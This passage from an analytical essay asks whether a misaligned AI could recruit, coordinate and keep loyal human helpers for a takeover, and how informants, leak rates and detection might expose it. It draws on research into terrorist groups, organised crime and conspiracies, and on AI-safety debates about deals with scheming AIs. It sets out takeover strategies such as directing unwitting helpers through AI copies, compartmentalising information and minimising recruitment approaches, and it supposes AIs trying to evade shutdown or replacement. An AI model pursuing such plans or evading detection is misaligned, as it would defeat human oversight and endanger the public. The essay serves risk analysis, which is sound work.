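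By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had scientific training, including doctoral studies, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

The biological programme apparently harmed nobody. The cult did kill people with chemical weapons, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it never came close to causing an apocalypse. Bleek blames the biological failure about equally on the cult's bungling and the difficulty of the task. The head of the programme lacked practical experience of the work. Solving one problem would probably not have been enough, because Bleek thinks several later ones would have stopped the cult.

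The membership figure overstates how many people were involved. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks and other crimes. Ordinary members helped too, by staffing production sites for example, but often without knowing what the work was for. Aum therefore had a few knowing helpers and a large supply of labour, which is close to what Karnofsky describes, except that it had no AI to supply the expertise. Its failure shows that thousands of followers and plenty of money can't make up for missing skill, but not what the same dozen people could have done with expert guidance. Bleek also warns against generalising from such an odd group.

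Some individuals have done great damage alone because they already had the skill or access they needed. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and politicians in the United States, and five people died. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had acted alone, but he died before he could be tried. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner deliberately crashed it, killing the other 149 people on board. Each of these attacks killed more people than Aum's whole biological programme.

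But neither attacker had to build anything large or keep it running, and neither gained any power. A plan to overpower states would require much more than one act of destruction. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Only a few thousand of them worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Most of the others built and ran the factories that made the bomb material, and few of them knew what it was for.

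An AI with the skills of the best physicists might have replaced much of Los Alamos, but it would still have needed the Manhattan Project's factory workers. Those workers served their own government in wartime, when secrecy was normal. An unknown company that hired 100,000 people for a secret project would attract far more questions. A few helpers could therefore much more plausibly enable an AI to sabotage something than to build a rival industrial economy.

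### Whether AI guidance makes novices competent

AI could increase the number of competent helpers by guiding ordinary people through specialists' jobs. Suppose 500 specialists can do a certain job, and 1% of five million technicians could do it with AI guidance. The qualified pool would grow from 500 to 50,500. But guidance would not help where few people have the necessary access, as with the 30 officials in the table.

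AI clearly helps people with unfamiliar work on a computer. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (2026), Brosch, Langer and colleagues gave occupational tasks to 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany. They randomly chose which apprentices could use ChatGPT, while the others had no internet access. On tasks deliberately beyond the apprentices' training, those with AI scored 26 to 31 percentage points higher. This somewhat overstates the benefit of AI, because in real life the others could have searched the web.

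But AI help does not make people as good as specialists. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes a similar trial in which 573 consultants attempted data science tasks that were outside their skills and that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. Consultants who used ChatGPT did better than those who didn't, but not as well as expert data scientists.

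*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology tasks done on a computer. Novices who had only the internet answered about 5% correctly. Those who could use AI answered more than 17% correctly, but still got most answers wrong.

The results for physical work are weaker. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether AI could help a novice do practical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models.

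Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. But people with AI tended to get further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

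That trial took place in the summer of 2025, and a repeat with current models could well find a larger effect. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only reason they failed. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

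Even with better advice, helpers may still lack some of the skills a plan needs. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors and not from reading. AI seems to help even professionals less with lab work than with desk work. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, by Hall, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found this pattern among researchers, although they use AI a great deal.

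Revill and Jefferson, however, argue that communications technology has already made practical knowledge somewhat less of a barrier. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives this some support, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching somebody do a task can apparently teach things that written instructions leave out. An AI that could watch a novice's hands through a camera and correct mistakes as they happened might come closer to a mentor than the chatbots of 2025 did.

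Novices guided by an AI also depend on it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that their consultants had learned anything lasting, but Brosch and colleagues found that their apprentices understood the tasks at least as well after using AI. Still, a novice who needs constant advice can't do much if the authorities cut the connection to the AI, whereas a specialist can carry on.

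An AI that replaced specialists with novices would probably need more people. If only one guided novice in 20 could complete a difficult job, the AI would need about 20 novices for each success, and any of them could report it.

### Robots as substitutes for people

An AI could also replace human helpers with robots. Manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. Cotra accepts that these are not yet very useful, but suspects that their control systems limit them more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots more capable.

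Lee thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem too. Robots can walk and dance, but picking up an object without crushing it is much harder for them because their hands have far worse touch and control than human hands. Robots also wear out. Lee says a prototype runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Six years before the interview, delivery robots on wheels, which are much simpler, seemed to Lee ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't.

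These disagreements lead to very different forecasts. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, gives a median estimate of 50 years, and thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Even good robots would take time to multiply. Starting from 10,000, their number would have to double between 11 and 12 times to reach 30 million. According to Davidson and Hadshar, the world's most recent doubling of robots took six years, and at that pace reaching 30 million would take about 70 years. They tentatively estimate that with abundant AI labour, robots could double in about a year, which would reduce the total to about 12 years. These figures assume that one robot replaces one worker, so the time would be shorter if robots worked day and night and longer if they broke down every week.

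A very intelligent AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra thinks it could direct people and robots in laboratory research that produced tiny machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks such machines could take decades to develop. Anyone who expects them soon should also expect AI to stop needing human labour soon, even if robot hands improve slowly.

Lee expects that before robots can do everything, specialised machines will take over 95 to 99% of many jobs, with a person doing the rest. If machines did 99% of the work of 30 million people, 300,000 people would still be needed. Each of them could do more damage by refusing, because so much machinery would depend on them, but the AI would also have far fewer people to persuade, pay or threaten. Cotra thinks that when AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few who are willing or coerced matter a lot to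 whether a takeover could work.

The argument that some people will always help therefore gets stronger as automation advances, until AI no longer needs anyone. After that, it hardly matters whether people would help, and much more depends on who can still switch off the robots. RAND researchers who studied the convergence of robotics and advanced AI expect the benefits of advanced robots to outweigh the risks in many settings, but warn that robots controlled by human-level AI could spread and threaten national security.

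## Whether an AI could direct its helpers and keep them loyal

An AI that found enough willing people would still have to judge what each of them could do, divide the work, check the results and replace anyone who quit or cheated. If a plan had ten jobs that all had to succeed, and each helper succeeded 90% of the time (an invented figure), the plan would succeed only about 35% of the time. If the AI could spot each failure and have someone try again once, each job would succeed 99% of the time and the whole plan about 90%. Managing helpers well could therefore matter as much to the AI as recruiting more of them.

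### What it costs to manage people in secret

The search alone could take a lot of effort. If one person in 100 agreed to help, one in five of those could do the work, and half of those finished it (all invented figures), the AI would have to approach 1,000 people for each finished job. Many applicants don't guarantee that the work gets done, as the unfilled places on RentAHuman show.

An AI could question applicants about their skills, but some might get their answers from another AI, and a conversation is a poor test of welding skill. Long service is also an unreliable sign of loyalty. Jacob Shapiro, who studies how terrorist groups manage their members, argues that the people who last longest in these groups tend to be less committed and less willing to volunteer for dangerous missions. Those who handle money and supplies also tend to be less committed, because their work is safer and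 they can keep some of the money for themselves.

Such problems are common even in groups whose members risk their lives for a cause. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) analysed 90 memoirs by people who had belonged to terrorist groups since 1880, and 57 described significant trouble caused by members who wanted different things than their leaders did. Al-Qaeda's military commander once rebuked an explosives expert who had taken 75,000 rupees for a family trip, spent 40,000 on the tickets and kept the rest. An AI's paid helpers would probably care less about its aims than these people cared about the aims of their groups.

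Distance makes cheating harder to detect, because a leader who sees only the result can't always tell laziness from bad luck. For example, Ahmed Ressam was planning to bomb Los Angeles airport in 1999, but American border officers stopped him because he was nervous, fumbling and sweating heavily. Shapiro and Siegel suggest that the officers might not have noticed him if he hadn't caught malaria in Afghanistan.

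An AI can check whether a server responds, but it needs a camera or a person to check whether a wall is sound. It could pay a second person to inspect the first one's work, but then it would have two people to manage, and both would have seen the site.

How an AI should treat a helper who fails depends on how many substitutes it has. In Shapiro and Siegel's model, a leader with an endless supply of identical operatives does best to drop anyone who fails. A leader with only two, one better than the other, may gain by forgiving some of the better one's failures. The leader may also use the worse one sometimes, so that the better one knows failure could mean losing work. An AI could easily replace someone who leased a warehouse and then stopped answering messages. If it had found only one official willing to waive an inspection, it would have to put up with that official's mistakes and demands.

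### Secrecy against efficiency

Ordinary organisations deal with these problems by keeping records, holding meetings and letting colleagues talk to each other, all of which are dangerous for a group in hiding. In 1986 French police seized a large cache of documents from the Basque group ETA, which they and the Spanish police used in a series of damaging raids. The following year the French police caught one of ETA's top leaders carrying a chart of the group's structure. Yet 25 of the 90 memoirs mention records or other monitoring that put members at risk, which suggests many leaders thought the control was worth the danger.

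In *The terrorist's dilemma*, Shapiro treats this as a problem that every such group faces. According to Marone's (2014) review, Shapiro expects the dilemma to be worse when members' wishes differ more from their leaders', when members are less sure which actions serve the cause, and when the government puts more pressure on the group. An AI using paid strangers who didn't know its plan would have the first two problems from the start, and the third as soon as anybody started looking for it.

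Research on organised crime describes a similar trade-off. Close coordination makes a criminal group more productive, but limiting what members tell each other makes it harder to detect. Manzi and Calderoni (2026), in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, credit Morselli and colleagues with formalising this trade-off in 2007. Manzi and Calderoni simulated five years of a drug trafficking organisation's activity, using data from a police investigation in Naples. Efficient versions of the group did better when the police made few arrests, but secretive versions were more likely to survive when the police made more.

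An AI would therefore have to choose its methods partly by guessing how hard people were looking for it. It might also expect its developer to replace it within months, in which case it couldn't use the slow, careful methods available to an AI that could wait for years.

But the trade-off is only a tendency. Crossley points out that real covert networks vary in structure more than early theories assumed. Marone points to a case in Shapiro's own book that fits the trade-off poorly. Between 1976 and 1979 the Provisional IRA, an armed group in Northern Ireland, reorganised itself and became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro attributes this partly to "new organizational technology" and considers such innovations rare. Marone asks what that phrase means, and whether the trade-offs are less rigid than Shapiro claims.

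### What many copies would change

An AI that could run many copies of itself might be able to organise its helpers far better than the IRA could. Karnofsky's illustrative figures allow for hundreds of millions of copies, so each helper could have one to give instructions, answer questions at any hour and remember every earlier conversation. Together, the copies could keep track of the whole plan. If an electrician were running late, the electrician's copy could tell the plumber's copy, which would give the plumber a new starting time. The two workers would not need to know or trust each other, or even know they were working on the same plan.

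This would remove much of the burden of communication and record keeping. Copies would have no personal expenses, so they could also replace the human middlemen whom Shapiro describes, provided the copies all wanted the same thing.

Some of the danger would remain elsewhere. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) models a group whose members can give each other incriminating information about themselves. Whoever holds the information can use it against the person it concerns, which encourages cooperation. But if the authorities catch the holder, they also catch everyone the holder has information about. When some members are much easier to catch than others, the group can do best by concentrating the information in one or two members who are hard to catch.

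A well-hidden AI would be suited to directing helpers, but its memory would then contain a complete list of them. Investigators might find that list in any copy of the AI with access to it, and the helpers' phones would still hold their messages.

Constant attention also can't make up for everything a helper lacks. Most of the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues failed even though they could consult AI models throughout. Novices may do better with better models, but a copy of the AI still can't make a helper turn up sober for work, or inspect work that the helper has already sealed behind a wall. The evidence that AIs can manage people is also limited. Andon Labs' agents have managed only a few workers, and they did so openly.

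### Why helpers might doubt an AI's promises

Some knowing helpers would want a reward that an AI could provide only after it had taken power, such as wealth, protection or a say in how it ruled. This creates what economists call a commitment problem:

1. The helper does the work before the takeover, and the AI promises a reward afterwards.
2. Once in power, the AI no longer needs the helper, and the reward would cost it something.
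3. No court could make the AI pay, and the helper could no longer punish it.
4. Unless the AI cares about keeping its word, it therefore has no reason to pay.
5. A helper who sees this in advance will not do the work in return for the promise.

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, analyses the same problem in human politics. In the model, a ruler collects an income, pays supporters a wage and has to defeat challengers who arrive at random. The value of being ruler is

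(R − ny) / (δ + λ(1 − p))

where R is the yearly income, n the number of supporters, y the yearly wage of each, δ the rate at which the ruler discounts future income, λ the average number of challengers a year and p the chance of beating one.

Suppose a ruler has an income of 100 a year and pays ten supporters 1 each. A challenger comes every five years on average, the two sides are evenly matched, and the discount rate is 5%. Ruling is then worth 600 to a ruler who pays the supporters. A ruler who cheats them all keeps the whole income but loses to the next challenger, so ruling is worth only 400. If no challenger will ever come, ruling is worth 1,800 to a ruler who pays and 2,000 to one who cheats. The ruler pays only because another challenger may come, so an AI that had ended all opposition would not have this reason to pay its helpers.

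In Myerson's model, a leader who deals with each supporter separately can cheat one without the others finding out. The supporters know this, so such a leader can credibly recruit only a limited number of them. A leader can recruit more by bringing supporters together in a court, where they would hear about any betrayal and could all withdraw their support. An AI that isolated its helpers would therefore protect its secrets but make its promises harder to believe.

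If the AI pays in advance for a small job, the helper doesn't have to trust it to pay. The AI then has to trust the helper to do the work, but it can limit that risk by paying in instalments instead. If it divides a $1,000 job into ten stages and pays $100 after each, the helper never risks more than $100 worth of work. The AI has a reason to keep paying as long as it needs the next stage.

A share of the future can't work this way, because the AI can't hand over in advance what it doesn't yet control. Anything it does hand over, such as money or a house, will be worth only as much as the AI later allows. The two sides also can't divide the takeover into small, equal exchanges, because at some point the AI becomes too strong for the helper to threaten. A third party could hold the reward until it was due, but only if that party could still stand up to the AI after the takeover.

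In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a larger bargain, in which a young AI promises humanity a significant fraction of the universe's resources if people let it become superintelligent. They expect the AI to break its word, since it probably wouldn't value promises for their own sake and nobody could punish it. Even a sincere promise might fail, because the AI could decide after becoming far more intelligent that the commitment had been foolish. People can't inspect an AI well enough to tell which promises it would keep.

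An AI that ruled the world could keep a single helper in luxury with almost none of its resources, far less than it would need to reward all of humanity, so even a slight preference for honesty might be enough to make it keep its promise. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would give up even small amounts of resources to keep a promise to humans, though they accept that weaker AIs may keep deals. The helper would have to rely on the AI's values, which nobody can yet check.

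Some people would make that bet anyway. Rulers have often betrayed the people who put them in power, and later rulers have still found backers. Someone who thought a takeover was inevitable might prefer a doubtful promise to none. The commitment problem also would not deter a successionist who wants AI to win, or someone devoted to a particular AI, because neither is helping for a reward.

### Rival AIs and deals with humans

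The calculation about challengers suggests that rival AIs could make an AI's promises more believable. An AI that still had to compete with rivals after seizing power would have a reason to keep rewarding its human supporters if they were useful in that contest. But a rival could also expose the AI's plan before it succeeded.

Researchers debated this possibility in July 2025, in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AIs take over. Lukas Finnveden, who has written about making deals with AIs, suggested that several AIs with separate origins might all be misaligned, overthrow humanity together and divide what they gained. Davidson asked why they would conspire with each other rather than with some group of humans. If even one of them sided with people,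 it could expose the others.

Davidson's question applies the arithmetic of willing helpers to the AIs, since a larger group of them is more likely to include an informer. If five rival AIs each had an independent 20% chance of informing (invented figures), the chance that at least one would do so would be about 67%. But AIs trained in similar ways might all make the same choice, and the choices of a million copies of one model could count as a single decision.

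Finnveden favoured offering deals to AIs but doubted that this would reliably prevent a takeover. If the AIs wanted as many resources as possible, people would have to offer them a large share of the future. Finnveden thought people were unlikely to make such an offer credibly, and put the chance below 50% even if the offer could prevent a takeover. AIs, by contrast, might not need to trust each other's promises, because they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover.

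Davidson replied that humans have an advantage in making promises because they can use legal institutions that they are committed to upholding. AIs that broke the law and lied to seize power would have less reason to believe each other, much as revolutionaries often turn on their own side. An AI might also settle for a modest reward if extra resources mattered less to it the more it had, and a few people could offer such a reward without all of humanity agreeing. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to pursue useful deals, and that humans might well not be. Finnveden agreed that a modest reward might satisfy some AIs, but thought a few individuals would struggle to offer lasting legal rights or real bargaining power without government support.

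An AI would have good reason to doubt a human offer, too. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, so a genuine offer could look like another test. Under the draft policy, a company would promise not to deceive its models in text between special markers that only designated staff could use. The company would also report quarterly on whether it had kept to the policy.

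*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* includes the objection that no company can be sure it will have the power to keep a long-term promise, even a sincere one. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can verify and complete soon. Such deals could also work best between an AI and a human helper.

Which of the two positions is more persuasive depends largely on how capable the AIs are. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on misaligned AIs that are unlikely to succeed in taking over and whose goals people could satisfy with fairly few resources. Such an AI might gain more from a modest, reliable reward than from joining a plot that would probably fail. Davidson's case is persuasive for AIs like these, while Finnveden's is more persuasive for AIs far more capable than people, which might expect to win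 and take everything.

Finnveden also warned that if AIs accused each other of being misaligned, people might eventually be unable to judge which ones were. Davidson thought some evidence might still be easy to understand, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself out of its developer's control. A plot that relied on human helpers would leave even plainer evidence. If a rival AI gave the police a helper's name, details of a payment and the address of a warehouse, the police could check all three without knowing which AI to trust.

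## Informants and the risk of being reported

Critics can reply that if some people will always help a misaligned AI, some will also inform on it. The formula for the chance of at least one willing helper also gives the chance of at least one informant, and that chance approaches certainty as more people learn of the plan. Informing is also easier than helping, because a helper may need a rare skill and years of patience, while an informant only has to tell the right person once. That report could expose everyone else involved.

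In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, Barnett (2024) uses this risk to explain why an AI might not attempt a takeover at all. Barnett thinks AIs whose goals differ from ours could often get what they want by working and trading legally. Even planning a takeover is risky for them, because somebody may expose the plan too early, and this "becomes more likely the more allies that you need to recruit". If Barnett is right, potential informants could protect people without reporting anything. But the threat of exposure deters only an AI that has something to lose. An AI that expected its developer to replace it next month might try anyway.

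Only people whom the AI approaches, who take part in its plans or who notice something can inform on it, and they will be a very small fraction of the world's eight billion people. But the AI can't find knowing helpers without approaching people, so a proponent who relies on a huge population of possible helpers has to accept that searching it creates possible informants.

### Counting approaches and reports

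If a plan needs five knowing helpers and 2% of people accept the AI's offers, the AI would have to approach about 250 people, and about 245 would refuse. If each person who refused had an independent 1% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody reported it would be 0.99^245, or about 8.5%. If half accepted, only about five would refuse, and the chance of no report would be about 95%.

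More generally, let h be the number of helpers needed, a the acceptance rate, r the reporting rate among those who refuse, and q the share of reports that lead somebody to act. The chance that no report leads to action is then

(1 − qr)^(h(1 − a)/a)

The table applies this to five helpers and a reporting rate of 1%. All the rates are invented.

| Acceptance rate | Approaches | Refusals | Chance of no report | Chance of no action, if one report in ten leads to action |
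|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 995 | 0.005% | 37% |
| 2% | 250 | 245 | 8.5% | 78% |
| 10% | 50 | 45 | 64% | 96% |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 95% | 99.5% |

The acceptance rate matters so much because it determines how many people learn of the approach without joining. Whether anyone believes the reports matters as much as how many people make them, because the formula contains only the product of q and r. If people report ten times as often but the police follow up a tenth as large a share of the reports, the result is the same.

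The model also supports Barnett's claim about allies. At an acceptance rate of 2%, the chance of no report is 61% for a plan that needs one helper, 8.5% for five and about 0.005% for 20. These figures slightly understate the AI's chances, because it might find enough helpers early and stop asking. Allowing for this raises the figure for five helpers from 8.5% to about 14%.

An AI could greatly reduce its risk of being reported by approaching only people who were likely to agree. But undercover police officers may also look for the places where such people gather, and would pretend to accept. If one in 20 apparent helpers were an officer, the chance that five helpers were all genuine would be 77%, even if nobody refused.

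Iran's recruitment of Israelis, with at least 70 arrests and more than 100 reported offers, gives a rough idea of realistic rates. The number of people approached is unknown, but it matters less because the model depends mainly on the number of reports for each person who accepts, which was about 1.4 here. At that ratio, an AI would expect about seven reports by the time it had five helpers, and would have less than one chance in 1,000 of avoiding them all. The true ratio could be lower, since some recruits have presumably escaped arrest, and the two counts may not cover the same period.

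These reports did not stop Iran's recruitment. Someone who reports an offer may have only a username and a few messages to show the police, and these might not lead them to any other recruit. So one report can stop a plan only if it includes something that leads investigators to the rest of the plan, such as a message they can trace to the AI's servers.

### How long insiders keep a secret

People who accept an offer can also inform later, or give the plan away by accident. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate how quickly this happens. If N people know a secret, and each has a probability p of exposing it in a given year, the chance that it comes out within t years is

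L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The formula assumes that N stays constant and that any leak exposes the whole conspiracy. Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. The first was PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left black men with syphilis untreated even after penicillin had become an effective cure. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic methods, which helped convict innocent people.

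| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated chance of a leak, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

To get these rates, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure. The limit falls to 1,257 people for ten years and 125 for a century. Grimes wanted to show that theories such as a faked moon landing are implausible because they would require hundreds of thousands of people to stay silent.

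For a plan with few helpers, however, the same formula gives a low risk of exposure. Five people would have a 0.02% chance of exposing a secret within ten years at the lowest of these rates, and about a 1.2% chance at the highest. If helpers behaved like these employees, the people who refused an AI would pose a much greater risk to it than the people who helped.

But an AI's helpers might be far less discreet. Many of the people in Grimes's count worked for organisations that trained them to keep secrets, and many could believe their work was lawful. A stranger who helped an AI for money would have neither reason to keep quiet, and the police might offer a lighter sentence in exchange for talking. If each of the five had a 5% chance of exposing the plan each year (an invented figure), the formula gives a 90% chance of exposure within ten years.

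The magazine Little Atoms soon pointed out that the paper's first equation gives wrong results when the number of conspirators changes over time, though it accepted that large conspiracies are very hard to hide. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the equation and noted that the main conclusions had assumed a constant number of conspirators.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen raises more serious objections in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He argues that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, which would make the estimated leak rates too high, since nobody knows how many secrets never have. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole workforces as conspirators, when many employees knew nothing. Grimes did this deliberately, because counting too many people lowers the estimated leak rate per person. Only 28 analysts did the hair comparisons at the centre of the FBI case, and counting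 them alone would raise the estimated rate from 245 to about 4,400 in a million. The two biases work in opposite directions, and a rate based on three cases could be wrong by a large factor either way.

Hagen also objects, following the philosopher M Dentith, that none of the three secrets was exposed by a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI laboratory, had taken no part in the misconduct. Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through a job at the health service that ran it. Snowden described discovering the surveillance rather than planning it. This objection weakens Grimes's model, but it also suggests that a hidden AI could be exposed even if every helper stayed loyal, because a helper's colleagues, landlord or family might notice something.

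Grimes's formula also leaves out people who refused to join. Hagen quotes research on accounting fraud by Dai and Handley-Schachler, who include anyone "approached to join the conspiracy" among those who might report it.

Finally, a secret may only have to last for a while. Hagen cites another philosopher, David Coady, who points out that many conspiracies succeed with temporary and imperfect secrecy. An AI would need to stay hidden only until it was safe from shutdown. If that took three weeks, an informant who came forward after a month would be too late.

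### How people discovered real plots

Records of terrorist plots show more directly how often informants matter. Strom, Hollywood and colleagues (2011), in *Building on Clues*, examined 86 plots between 1999 and 2009 to kill people or do catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure in attacks on American targets. The plotters carried out 18, and the authorities foiled the other 68.

Members of the public supplied the first clue in 20 of the foiled plots, federal law enforcement in another 20, state and local police in 15, and intelligence agencies in 13. In 29 cases the clue was a report of a specific plot. Twelve of these reports were tips from the public, and another 12 came from undercover agents or informants whom a plotter had tried to recruit. Recruitment attempts therefore exposed nearly a fifth of the foiled plots without any ordinary citizen having to refuse and report.

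Plots by people acting alone also reached the point of attack more often (nearly 30%, compared with 16% of plots by groups). This fits the idea that each additional person is a risk, though people acting alone may choose simpler attacks that leave fewer chances to stop them.

Studies differ on how large a part the public plays. START (2017), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, found that the authorities had completely or partly foiled 82% of jihadist plots in the United States. Most of those cases involved surveillance or government informants who entered the plot early. Tip-offs from the community started the investigation in 13 cases, and tip-offs from family members in three.

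Tips mattered more in a newer and broader collection of over 600 mass attack plots. Public reporting stopped almost two-thirds of the foiled plots that the researchers highlighted, according to *Five Things About Protecting Against Mass Attacks* (2023) by the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency. The institute lists attempts to recruit others among the warning signs.

That high proportion may partly reflect the kind of person who plans such an attack. Peterson and Densley (2026), in *Trends and Recommendations*, write that mass shooters usually reveal their intentions beforehand through threats, social media posts or remarks to people they know. Many are in a suicidal crisis, and more than a third of the 202 shooters in their database killed themselves during the attack. A person who secretly rents servers for an AI presumably wants to stay free and spend the money,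 and so has less reason to tell anyone.

Friends are also more likely to recognize the danger in a threat to shoot people than in a remark about renting servers. These studies therefore probably overestimate how often the public would report someone helping an AI with routine work. They may be a better guide for plans that require an obviously violent or dangerous act. Even then, the records leave out plots that ended before anyone heard of them, and may leave out some that intelligence agencies stopped in secret.

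### When a report changes nothing

Proponents can reply that most of an AI's helpers might have nothing to report. The calculation with 245 refusals assumes that the AI told people enough to alarm them. If it offered them a building job or a few hours of data entry, the people who turned it down would know only that they had been offered ordinary work. The more of a plan an AI can carry out with unwitting helpers, the less protection informants provide.

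People who receive a suspicious offer may take it for an ordinary scam. Many would delete the message, and a police officer who received a complaint might file it with other complaints about online fraud. Strom and colleagues interviewed 20 people at a police department, intelligence agencies and regional intelligence-sharing centres, and found that each organisation used its own form for reports of suspicious activity. Analysts often judged these reports subjectively, based on their past experience. One interviewee said the difficulty was using the information they already had, not gathering more.

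Strom and colleagues suggest judging a report by whether what it describes is threatening, atypical, significant, credible and specific. A complaint that an anonymous client wanted to lease a warehouse would do badly on most of these tests, while an engineer's report that a stranger had offered to pay them to disable a safety system would do much better. Informants should therefore be most useful against the parts of a plan that need a specialist to do something plainly improper. An AI would also struggle to find unwitting help for those parts.

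Even a good warning may not stop an attack. Strom and colleagues found references to early clues in seven of the 18 attacks that went ahead, and in four of those cases nobody had pursued the clue fully. Almost a year before the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School, somebody complained that one of the killers was bragging online about building bombs. The police found a small bomb near his home that matched the description, but they never carried out the search they had prepared paperwork for.

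Before a man tried to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, his father told American officials that his son held extremist views and had disappeared. The officials opened a file on the son but did not add him to the terrorist screening database because they had too little specific information. He boarded the flight, and many people survived only because the bomb failed to go off.

In another case, the FBI saw messages between an army officer and a cleric who supported terrorism, and concluded that they were research for a paper the officer was writing. The officer later carried out the shootings at Fort Hood in Texas. An investigator who asked why a company was buying so many computers might accept an innocent explanation just as readily.

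Organisations may also ignore a warning because it embarrasses them. Whitehurst's superiors disregarded several hundred letters he wrote to them about the FBI laboratory between 1992 and 1997, and the problems became public only in 1998. In the model, each letter would count as a report that failed. A company that had lost control of an AI might similarly hesitate to believe an employee whose report would force it to shut down a valuable product.

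But governments and companies can change how they handle reports. Peterson and Densley recommend making threats easy to report and having staff ready to assess each report quickly. In the example with 245 refusals, acting on half of all reports instead of a tenth would reduce the chance that no report is acted on from 78% to 29%, even if nobody became more willing to report. Trust also affects how many people report. Strom and colleagues estimate that tips from the public and informants helped to stop about 40% of the foiled plots, and warn that ethnic or religious profiling could alienate people who might otherwise come forward.

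### Patterns that no single helper sees

Critics can answer some of these objections by noting that a plan may leave traces that nobody involved would think to report. If 200 workers each ran one errand for an AI, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of finding it suspicious enough to report, the chance of at least one report would be about 2%. But a payment company might see one account paying all 200 workers, and a job site might see every listing posted from the same account.

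Some evidence suggests that this kind of detection works. The joint operations by police and banks found both unwitting and knowing money mules, and researchers spotted apparently automated accounts on RentAHuman using only public listings. Detection can also begin with the AI's activity, as it did at the AI Security Institute.

Investigators can also find a plan while looking for something else. In 12 of the 68 foiled plots that Strom and colleagues studied, the first clue came from a criminal investigation with no known link to terrorism. Half of these investigations involved crimes that terrorists often commit to prepare an attack, such as robbery and counterfeiting. The others involved things like traffic stops and parole violations. The more people an AI employs, the more likely the police are to stop one of them for an unrelated reason, though they would still have to recognise any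 evidence of the plan they found.

There is much less evidence that investigators find plots by linking scattered pieces of information. Strom and colleagues could attribute only three of the 68 full investigations to such links. They caution that public sources probably understate this kind of work because much of it is secret. They recommend automated searches of large databases, such as emergency call records, to find reports whose importance the call-taker missed. AI systems could now read far more of these records than human analysts can, and a rival AI might recognise signs that people would overlook.

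Searching for patterns also produces false alarms. If a bank had ten million business accounts and its software wrongly flagged one in 1,000, staff would have to examine 10,000 innocent customers, perhaps to find one account that belonged to an AI. The information may also be spread across companies that don't share it. A bank sees the payments, a job site sees the listings, and an electricity supplier sees the power use, but none necessarily sees the whole plan. Before the attempted bombing in 2009, American agencies held several pieces of information about the plot, but nobody put them together in time.

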